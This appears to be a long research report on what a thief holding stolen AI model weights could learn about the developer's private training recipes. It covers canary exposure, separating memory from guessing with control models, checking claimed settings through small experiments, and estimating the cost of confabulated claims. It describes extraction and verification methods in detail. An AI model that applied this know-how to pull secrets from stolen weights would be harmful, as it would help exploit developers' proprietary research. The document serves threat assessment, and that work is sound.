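The most probable candidate has rank 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to reach the secret. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains that a secret the model has not memorised falls around the middle of the ranking on average, which gives an exposure of about 1.

In one example, the researchers trained a small model on financial news with the sentence "The random number is 281265017" added. The model ranked that number first among all billion possibilities and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. But if asked to continue the sentence, the model would most likely have started with 0, because the most probable number overall does not always begin with the most probable first digit. The weights can thus contain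 a number that would not appear in the model's answers.

Carlini and colleagues knew which number to look for, but a thief would have only the model's ranking of the candidates, and some candidate always comes first. A wide gap in probability between first and second place would suggest memorization if every candidate had been equally likely beforehand, as random digits are. But a model with no information about a training run would probably still rank 0.0003 far above 0.00037 as the run's learning rate. To interpret the gap, the thief would need to know how a control model ranks the same candidates.

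*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used exposure to study what models retain from fine-tuning. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's GPT-OSS-20B model to sort bank customers' queries. They added 64 invented customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. They ranked each code against all 10,000 possibilities, so the highest possible exposure was 13.29.

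The median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the customer's message didn't contain the code, but was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when it did, because the model had learned to copy the code without associating it with the customer. When the researchers replaced the code in the message with a different one, the model always copied the replacement.

This suggests that how a developer trains an internal assistant affects what a thief could learn from it. The model may retain few of the numbers in a log if it is trained to summarise logs given in the prompt, but it has to memorise a run's settings if it is trained to state them in reply to questions that don't include them. This inference applies only to fine-tuning on replies, because in pretraining the model learns to predict every token of a log, including the numbers.

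Even one appearance in training left a trace. In a similar experiment with a model that reads screenshots, the researchers hid a random code in the image and trained the model to type it. After a single appearance, the code's median exposure was 4.11 out of a possible 14.29, which puts it in the top 6% of 20,000 candidates. When the training data also included other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median exposure of the code that appeared once rose to 6.99, or the top 0.8%. A developer who knows the code can detect this trace. But the 20,000 candidates were only a sample of nearly nine trillion possible codes. If the true code ranked equally high among all of them, a thief would still have about 500 billion candidates to consider in the first case and 70 billion in the second, with no way to check any of them.

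The learning-rate schedule can reverse the effect of when text appears in training. Wei and colleagues found that models remember text best if they see it late in pretraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning with a constant learning rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they came in the last fifth. With a cosine schedule, under which late examples change the weights very little, the figures were 8.76 and 1.32. A developer that adds its research records at the end of training may therefore expose more or less of them, depending on the schedule.

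Schwarzschild and colleagues advise developers to run such tests with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place, because a low result in one case is poor evidence of low risk in the others. A developer who planted canaries only in examples where the model could copy them would measure almost no exposure, and could miss settings the model had learned from examples without the log.

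## How can a good guess be told from a memory?

Repeated sampling, token probabilities and probes help show whether a claim is likely to be true, but not how the model got it. Likelihood tests look for training text, but a single recipe setting is too short for them to test. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of memory when a model that never saw the answer would rarely get it right.

### Guessing which idea works better

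Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, described each without its results, and asked models which had won on more benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they used. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the methods, and counted the answer as correct only if it was right both times.

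GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool for searching older papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five researchers in the field scored 48.9%.

The test closest to private research used 33 pairs from projects that had never appeared online, each comparing a new idea with its baseline. The system got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to unpublished work.

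Suppose a stolen model answers that one technique beat another, and the thief somehow confirms it. A model that remembered the result would always be right, and one that guessed as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would be right 77% of the time. The confirmation would therefore make the odds that the model remembered the result only 1.3 times higher.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan reached the same figure with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to pick the winner of each pair. The model had to pick correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

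Some of that 77.1% could come from memory. The test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years as the training pairs, though with different ideas, and Qwen3-8B may have read many of the papers in pretraining. On results from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7%, and a version trained to reason before answering scored 49.1%. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, the two models scored 63.4% and 67.5%. The drop could come from unfamiliar subjects or from papers the model had not read, and the test design can't separate these causes.

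### Guessing the size of an effect

Picking a winner is easier than predicting a score. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to small machine-learning programs for eight past competition tasks, then ran each change. Five models predicted the new score from the task, the code, the old score and the proposed change.

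The best predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the 269 ideas that the researchers could analyse. It was much worse at predicting the size of the change (R² = 0.49, meaning its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real outcomes). All five models underestimated large changes. Results also varied by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. A stolen model could therefore easily have guessed that removing some component hurt performance, but it would be less likely to guess that the loss was 0.7 points.

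Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the error was random variation between training runs. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated this variation. TasteVal is a benchmark in which a model designs a series of experiments and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them on a single GPU. For the prediction test, the researchers took 1,173 of these experiments from four tasks. A model saw the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores, and predicted the next score. They measured

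scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

and capped each value at 2. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608. To find the smallest error anyone could achieve, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds. The scores varied enough that a predictor who knew each experiment's true average would still have an error of 0.211. They treat this as a lower bound, because the coding agent can also implement the same description in different ways. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

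This noise helps tell memory from prediction. If scores in a series typically change by two points, an error of 0.211 is about 0.4 points. Assuming the noise follows a bell curve, even an ideal predictor would match a score logged to two decimal places less than 1% of the time. A model that remembered the log could match it every time. But a thief doesn't have the log to check against, and repeating the experiment would give a slightly different score.

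Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model with web access judge how new the methods were in 540 final submissions from 18 models. It found that most either tuned a known recipe or combined published components. None contained a structural component missing from the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. If a stolen model describes a working method that isn't derived from published ones, that is better evidence of memory than a well-chosen setting. The method has to work because a model can easily make up a new one that doesn't.

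### Comparing with a control model

A control model's answers show what a thief could guess without stealing anything. If the control gives the same answer as the stolen model, that answer is not evidence that the stolen model revealed a secret.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the formal version of this comparison. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as

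mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

where A is the training method, S is a random part of the training data that includes the text x, S′ is one that leaves it out, and L is the model's accuracy on x. A large difference means that models do well on x because they trained on it. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, the original experiments used 400 models, and the texts with large differences were generally unconventional ones, including tables, bullet lists and text in capitals. Settings files and tables of results might behave in a similar way.

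A thief would have one stolen model and perhaps one or two substitutes. For example, the thief might ask the stolen model and a substitute about the optimiser settings of a named run.

| Setting | Stolen model | Control model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum (how much of each update carries over into the next) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero) | 0.037 | 0.1 |

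A momentum of 0.9 is a common default, and the thief could have got it from the control model. The weight decay of 0.037 is more interesting because it doesn't seem to come from general knowledge. It could be a memory or an invention, since invented numbers can easily be unusual too.

The share of unusual answers that are genuine depends on how often the stolen model invents one. Suppose the model has learned the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions about settings, and the developer used the conventional value in 70 of these and an unusual one in 30. On the other 900 questions, the stolen model usually gives the conventional value but sometimes makes up an unusual one, which is always wrong. The control model always gives the conventional value, and the thief keeps only the answers on which the two models differ.

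| How often the model invents an unusual value when it has no memory | Invented values kept | Genuine values kept | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 30 | 77% |
| 5% | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| 20% | 180 | 30 | 14% |

Without the comparison, only 10% of the answers would be memories, and most of those would be conventional settings of little value. The comparison therefore helps in every row, but a thief would not know which row applied, because nobody has published the rate in the first column for questions about training runs. Repeated sampling would lower that rate.

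### Why the comparison can mislead

The ideal control would be the stolen model retrained without the private records, but a thief can't build it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders don't know the exact training procedure. Anyone who knew it well enough to retrain the model this way would already have most of the recipe.

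Any substitute will differ from the stolen model in other ways, and some of those differences can look like secrets. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had R² values of 0.13 and 0.18, far below Opus 5.5's 0.49. A thief who compared a stolen frontier model with an open-weight one might mistake better research judgement for private knowledge.

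Chance can also make a guess look like a memory. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that never saw a text but, because of randomness in training, has a 50% chance of predicting it unusually well. Testing the model on other unseen texts would raise no false alarms, although the test would be wrong about this text half the time. A stolen model could likewise strongly favor a weight decay of 0.037 by accident, and checking its other answers would not reveal this.

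It is also hard to be sure that the control model never saw the material. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* attributes this difficulty to web data containing copies and near-copies of the same content from many sources. A control model released after the theft could have learned the technique from a later paper. The thief would then wrongly conclude that the stolen model had only guessed, but would lose little because the technique would already be public. A rival developer's model poses a different problem if the rival had made the same discovery and trained the model on its own research records.

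*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls swapping the model a weaker control than keeping the model and swapping the data, as *RECAP* did with newly published books. A developer could run this stronger test on its own model by leaving some research records out of training and asking about them later. Correct answers about those records would show how much the model can work out without having seen them. Without this test, a developer could count good guesses as leaks and overestimate what a theft would expose.

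Even a perfect control would not show that the stolen model recalled a particular fact, because private data can also improve a model's guesses. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the results of machine-learning programs. On 1,700 programs held out of its training, the model was more accurate than three methods that copied results from the training records, such as the result of the most similar program. A model trained on a developer's experiments might likewise guess the right setting for a run that appears in no record, and a thief could not get that informed guess elsewhere.

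### If a recipe works, does its origin matter?

A thief wants a better model, so an invented recipe that produces one is as useful as the developer's own, and the thief doesn't need to know where it came from. Current models produce useful recipes. In the main TasteVal experiment, the best human attempt took 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were small and had quick, clear scores, which makes them easier than much frontier research.

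But if this argument is right, the private records are less valuable to a thief, because a thief who only wants workable ideas can ask any strong model. The records add value only if they lead to better choices than a control model would make. There is good reason to think they do, because a genuine setting is usually the result of a search, and the developer's records also show which options it tried and rejected. An invented weight decay of 0.037 might work, but it gives no information about nearby values.

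In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such records help. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours to run. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes it had not seen by how much each would help. Without records, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.51 across five settings (1 would be a perfect ranking). With records from the same setting in the prompt, it was 0.77.

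Extra reasoning did not make up for missing records. In one setting, Opus 5 scored 0.65 at maximum reasoning effort without records and 0.89 at low effort with them. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. Wang and colleagues recommend also keeping records of experiments that did not improve performance, because these are useful for later predictions too.

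Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, tested whether records lead to better proposals. They gave GPT-6-sol, a frontier model, 300 experiment records and trained language models with the changes it suggested. For models that write one token at a time, the share of proposals that made results worse fell from 52.5% to 29.6% with the records. The records therefore helped rule out bad ideas, but they didn't raise the average gain, which was 6.5 thousandths of a bit per byte without records and 6.2 with them. The two papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent evidence.

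In both studies the records were real and the model could read them in its prompt. A stolen model would have to reproduce them from its weights, and neither study tested records that contained inventions. False records of failure could do more lasting damage than false records of success. The thief may discover an invented success by trying the setting, but an invented failure gives them a reason not to try it, so they may never find out that it works. Failed runs are also among the details that a model is least likely to have memorised.

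A stolen model might still have absorbed useful judgement from records that it can't recite. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the kind of training. When they fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the 300 recorded proposals, its average result worsened from −7.9 to −12.2 thousandths of a bit per byte. Imitating only the successful proposals gave an even worse average of −23.0. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 17.1, but it was far more deliberate than adding a folder of logs to the training data. Another model predicted the gain from each proposal, and occasional real experiments corrected those predictions.

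Genuine records can also mislead a thief who doesn't know the developer's starting point. Wang and colleagues describe a test of a variant of Muon, an optimiser. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple method that averaged the most similar records predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the setting being tested already used Muon, and the change made results worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had no records, but it predicted that results would worsen by 0.035 because it could see the starting configuration. A stolen model that correctly recalls that a change helped, but not what it replaced, could lead a thief to the same mistake.

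## Can small experiments confirm a claimed recipe?

A thief with some computing power can check a claimed setting by training another model with it and measuring the result, without relying on the stolen model's confidence. Whether such a check is possible, and how much computing it takes, depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Examples | Cheapest useful check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts visible in the weights | Number of layers, vocabulary size | Read the weight file |
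| Choices that also affect small models | Optimiser, learning-rate schedule, data filter | Train small models with and without the choice |
| Effects that appear or change with size | Stability, interactions between ingredients, final test scores | Train a model near full size |
| History | Why the team made a choice, which runs failed | None |

Similar claims can fall into different rows. Query-key normalisation and the z-loss are both remedies for unstable training. Query-key normalisation rescales numbers inside the attention layers and, in a common version, has learned weights, which would show up as extra tensors in the file. The z-loss is an extra penalty during training and adds no tensors. Anyone with the file could confirm a claim about query-key normalisation in seconds, but would have to train models to test one about the z-loss.

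### Why a correct layer count proves little

Suppose a stolen model answers 50 questions about its architecture and all 50 answers match the weight file. If those questions were a random sample of everything the thief wanted to know, the thief could be 95% confident that at least 94% of the model's other answers were right too. But facts about architecture appear in a developer's records far more often than run details do, so the model is more likely to have memorised them.

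Suppose the model remembers all 200 settled design choices in the invented archive used earlier, half of the 100,000 details copied into several reports, and 5% of the 300,000 details logged once. It would score 100% on architecture but remember only 16% of all the facts in the archive.

A wrong layer count is more informative, because a model that gets often-repeated facts wrong will probably do worse on rare ones. But pretraining data must exist before the run ends, so any research records in it mostly describe earlier models. A stolen model could therefore fail the check by correctly recalling its predecessor's layer count. For the same reason, it can recall its own final test scores only if the developer added them in later training.

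### What carries over from small runs

Small runs are attractive because smaller models take far less compute to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, when training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

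A setting from a large run is rarely right for a small one. In a test on small image classifiers in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width (the number of units in each layer) grew from 256 to 8,192. In an ordinary network, some outputs grow in proportion to the width after a single training step, while other parts hardly change. The paper proposes a set of rules, called the maximal update parametrisation, that rescale each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width. Under these rules, the best learning rate stays roughly the same at every width.

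The researchers used the method to tune a 40-million-parameter model, then copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. The large model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison wasn't clean, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and ran at lower numerical precision. A translation experiment gives clearer evidence that the method's rules matter, because training diverged when the researchers copied settings from a model a quarter as wide without applying the rules.

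*Tensor Programs V* lists the learning rate, its schedule, momentum and the size of the starting weights as settings that transfer. Dropout and weight decay do not, because they control overfitting, and the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) later gave rules for weight decay, batch size and training length. The team tuned a 50-million-parameter model, then used its settings in a run with about 600 times the compute, adjusting them only by these rules.

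Testing a claimed setting therefore requires knowing the developer's scaling rules as well as the setting itself. Suppose a stolen model gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for a long run, and the thief tests it in a run with a hundredth as many steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so the equivalent in the short run is about 0.003. Earlier work that they cite found exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on model size, which would give a range of 0.0012 to 0.0075. Testing 0.0003 in the short run would make a genuine setting look bad.

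Learning-rate schedules are harder to test in short runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules at five training lengths, and the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. *Tensor Programs V* found that the ranking of schedules held across model widths, but it kept the training length fixed in that test.

A gain can also shrink as models grow. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared one set of settings for the whole model with separate settings for each type of component. To reach the same loss, the shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training in the small model but 1.32 times as much in the large one. A small test would correctly show that separate settings help, but would greatly overstate how much.

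Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments mislead mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and looked for a scaling law, a smooth relation between model size and loss. They couldn't see one when they tried 4 random configurations at each size. The relation was still unreliable with 16, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. The difference between two small runs, one with a claimed ingredient and one without, may therefore mostly reflect how well each happened to be tuned.

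They then tried their method on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle, whether a transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after its main computations. Their 1,535 runs used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model and favoured placing the layers before, which is now the standard answer. This is encouraging for anyone testing a stolen recipe. But when Lourie and colleagues let the two designs have different minimum losses, their fitted curves predicted that placing the layers after would give lower loss at sizes beyond those they tested. They knew the accepted answer, whereas someone testing an unpublished claim would have to choose between the two fits without it.

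Of the claims that take little compute to test, those about data filters are the hardest to confirm. Lourie and colleagues warn that equal loss implies equal ability only when the training data stay the same, so a filter can lower a small model's loss without making it more capable. The thief also lacks the developer's raw data, and a filter that helps one collection of text may not help another.

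### What changes with size

Some instabilities seen in large training runs also appear in small models at high learning rates. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of them in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. In one, attention scores grow until each token attends to a single other token, a problem that had disrupted a 22-billion-parameter image model. In the other, the model's raw outputs drift away from the probabilities they should represent. The remedies used in the large runs, query-key normalisation and the z-loss, also worked in the small models. The researchers also used the growth of attention scores in small models to predict correctly that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01.

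So a claim such as "the z-loss fixed our divergence" can be partly tested with little compute. But Wortsman and colleagues knew which failures to look for. They studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes in the loss, so their method may be no use for testing a claimed remedy for spikes.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that models became more sensitive to the learning rate as they grew, while Lourie and colleagues found that good configurations became more common with size. The difference may come from how they measured. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate a thousandfold, which includes values at which large models fail outright, and kept the number of steps fixed. Lourie and colleagues increased the data along with the parameters and counted the configurations that came close to the best. If both are right, small errors in a recalled setting do little harm to a large run,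 but a badly wrong learning rate harms it more than it would a small run.

The gain from a technique may depend on size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute the transformer, the design behind current language models, saves over the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The paper extrapolates a 77-fold saving at the scale of leading models in 2017. Most other changes it tested, including newer activation functions and optimisers, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, usually less than half.

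Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for the research institute Epoch AI, similarly separates advances that help at every scale from those that help only at large scale. Three advances of the first kind together cut the compute needed for a 165-million-parameter model by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is an example of the second kind. Its benefits were not apparent in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models, but it became important as models grew. Josephson concludes that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

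A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* calls this conclusion false because the three largest advances it identifies were first developed at tiny scale, and adds that careful analysis of small runs might predict large gains. This is a strong objection to the claim about discovery, but it matters less for someone testing a single recalled technique, since a gain that grows with size can still be too small to detect in one small experiment. Josephson also admits classifying advances partly from the literature instead of testing each at several sizes.

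Ingredients also affect one another. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from their separate tests and predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but the actual saving with everything combined was 7.9-fold. A thief who confirmed each ingredient alone could overestimate the whole recipe's saving almost threefold.

A training choice that works better in a small model sometimes works worse in a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), showing a model the same data 36 times worked better than showing it 24 times at 35 million parameters, but clearly worse at 80 million. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that rankings of post-training methods at three billion parameters or fewer did not predict the ranking at seven billion, partly because the larger models differed mainly in how reliably they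 put answers in the required format.

The evidence on training data is mixed. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), earlier studies found many datasets that looked better at 150 million parameters but worse at one billion. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), however, a simple formula fitted to 512 blends of data in tiny models predicted most of the ranking of new blends at one billion parameters. Ranking blends of the same sources may be easier than ranking datasets built in different ways.

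### Detecting a one-point gain

Suppose a stolen model outputs the claim that a change to post-training raised accuracy on a test by one percentage point. The thief trains one model with the change and one without, and compares their scores. Even if the change does nothing, the scores will differ, because each run uses a different random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the data.

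*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* gives figures for this noise. When the researchers repeated training with the same method and a new seed, the standard deviation of the scores, σ, was 0.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.01 points for a three-billion-parameter one. Switching between the methods' loss functions (the formulas that training minimises) changed accuracy by only about one point. The number of runs needed for each version, n, is roughly

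n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

where d is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The table applies this to a gain of one point.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs of each version | Chance that a single pair of runs points the wrong way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.61 points | 6 | 12% |
| 2.01 points | 64 | 36% |

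The two standard deviations come from three seeds and two seeds, so either could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would change the number of runs needed fourfold. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the same calculation and warns that its results hold only to an order of magnitude. It also says that two single runs must differ by more than 2.77σ before the gap exceeds what seeds alone would produce. For the post-training figures, that threshold is 1.7 points or 5.6 points, so one pair of runs can't confirm a one-point gain in either model.

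Test questions also add noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a single trained model had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across evaluation seeds on some maths tests. One of these tests had 30 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by about three points. Researchers often report only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but in one project, described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

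Pretraining loss is a finer measure than test accuracy. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for each version and, in one comparison, could rule out a loss improvement of more than about 0.005. A thief who is content to measure loss may therefore need fewer runs to test claims about pretraining than claims about test accuracy.

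This kind of check takes many runs, but unlike sampling, token probabilities and probes, it lets the person running it set the false-alarm rate in advance without needing private facts to calibrate it. Suppose a thief tests 100 claimed changes, of which 20 really gain one point and 80 do nothing. With the smaller noise figure, the test would take 606 runs, six for each change and six for a shared baseline. The thief would detect about 16 of the 20 real gains and wrongly accept about two of the other changes, so 89% of the accepted changes would work. With the larger noise figure, the same test would take 6,464 runs.

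A failed replication doesn't show that the model made up the claim, because the developer's original result may have been noise. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* notes that pretraining comparisons at this scale rarely repeat runs with new seeds, and cites two studies of models with one to eight billion parameters that ran each method once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, doesn't accept a two-point accuracy gain measured with one seed. An internal log could easily contain such gains, and a model that recalled the log perfectly would repeat the developer's mistake.

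### A working setting may not be the developer's

A successful experiment shows that the claimed setting works, but many settings do. Lourie and colleagues drew configurations at random and found that 7.9% of them at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% at 134 million, came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss.

If one in ten of the configurations a stolen model states is genuine, and the genuine ones always pass such a test, then about 58% of those that pass at 4 million parameters would be genuine. At 134 million parameters, the share would be about 28%, because invented configurations pass more often. Both figures are probably too high, because a good model's inventions should work more often than random draws, and some genuine configurations will fail because they suit a much larger run. The 4-million-parameter model separates genuine configurations from random ones better,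 but mistakes in translating the settings also do the most damage at that size.

Whether the model recalled a setting or guessed it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a setting that works, but it does matter for the rest of the recipe. Suppose a stolen model describes an optimiser setting, a data filter and a remedy for instability in one answer, and a small experiment confirms the optimiser setting. If the thief takes that result as proof that the model remembers the recipe, they may also trust the remedy, which they can't test without a huge run. But if the setting was a good guess, its success shows nothing about the remedy. An unconventional claim that passes a test is better evidence for the other claims, because the model is less likely to have guessed it.

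### Claims that experiments can't settle

A training run can show that one option beats another, but not why a team chose it. The developer may have picked a batch size to suit its hardware or because a deadline ruled out further tests, and a technical reason invented by the model would fit the experimental result just as well. The real reason affects whether the choice makes sense for someone with different hardware or more time.

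A claim that a method failed is useful because it saves the reader an experiment, but the only way to check the claim is to run that experiment. Verifying that a method failed at 100 billion parameters would cost about as much as the developer's original run. A small run is cheaper, but a method that fails in a small model might still prove useful in larger ones, as multi-query attention did. Most people would have to take such claims on trust or ignore them.

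### What replication costs

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. This is easier than reproducing a half-remembered recipe, because the papers are complete and true. The benchmark divided the replications into 8,316 separately graded tasks, developed with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21.0% on average, and agents did not beat a group of doctoral researchers on a subset of the papers. That agent used a model from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Because running the experiments was expensive, the benchmark also has a light version that grades the code without executing it, according to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025). A thief would still have to run the experiments, because they need the results.

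Newer tests suggest that writing and running the code is no longer the main obstacle. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU time for each. The agents fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and completed all the engineering with only some logistical support. They used less than half of the money for model usage, so this labour cost under $1,500 per project.

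But the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' submissions. The agents dropped promising ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets and then presented the underpowered negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on an approach after five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

A thief who used such agents to check a list of claims would risk discarding genuine techniques on weak evidence. The risk is probably smaller than the two rejections suggest, because testing a stated recipe is a narrower task than answering an open question, and a person could fix the number of runs in advance. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions, and stronger models have appeared since.

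When a claim needs a run near full size, compute costs much more than the agents' labour. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for its final V3 run. At that price, testing one ingredient with three runs that include it and three that leave it out would cost about $34 million. Testing on a smaller model would cost less, but smaller models are least reliable for claims about final scores and how ingredients interact.

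Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in another Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Research compute over about a year | Share spent on final runs of released models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
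| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs, and the amounts have grown since. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

These shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They also measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The remainder includes synthetic data and models the companies never released, as well as the ablations and failed ideas that true records would contain.

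Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from others what works and skip some of the exploration. MiniMax's share fits this and Z.ai's doesn't, so data from three companies can't show how much a follower saves. A thief with a partly invented recipe would save less than one with a reliable account, because they would have to run some of the skipped experiments to check the recipe. The thief should save the most on settings that took a long search to find, since a developer may have trained hundreds of configurations to find a value that a thief could test in a dozen runs.

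## How much does confabulation add to a thief's costs?

Confabulation costs a thief money when they pay to test a claim that the model made up, and it lowers the quality of the model they train when they use a made-up claim in their recipe without testing it. Nobody has measured either effect for a stolen model. The example below uses hypothetical round numbers to show how the two combine.

### A worked example

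Suppose a stolen model makes 100 claims about its developer's training runs, of which 30 are genuine and 70 are invented. The thief asks about each one many times and keeps the claims on which the answers agree. If this check accepts 80% of genuine claims and 20% of inventions, the thief keeps 24 genuine claims and 14 inventions, so 63% of the 38 remaining claims are genuine.

Next the thief applies a probe with the same two rates. If its errors are independent of the sampling check's, the probe keeps on average 19.2 of the 24 genuine claims and 2.8 of the 14 inventions, which raises precision to 87%. But if an invention that passed the sampling check has a 60% chance of passing the probe too, 8.4 inventions remain on average and precision is 70%. The thief loses about five genuine claims either way.

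A recipe needs many correct details at once, so small differences in precision matter a great deal. The chances of getting every part of a ten-part recipe right are as follows.

| Checks used | Precision per part | Chance that all ten parts are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling only | 63% | 1% |
| Sampling and an unrelated probe | 87% | 25% |
| Sampling and a probe that makes related mistakes | 70% | 3% |

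These chances assume that an error in one part doesn't make an error in the next more likely. But Chakrabarti found that inventions tend to follow inventions in long answers. Such clustering would produce more wholly genuine recipes and more mostly invented ones at the same average precision.

The 1% is the chance of reproducing the developer's recipe exactly, and most thieves don't need an exact copy. If each part the thief accepts has a 63% chance of being genuine, the recipe still contains about six genuine parts on average, and a wrong batch size may only make training a little less efficient.

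### The price of testing

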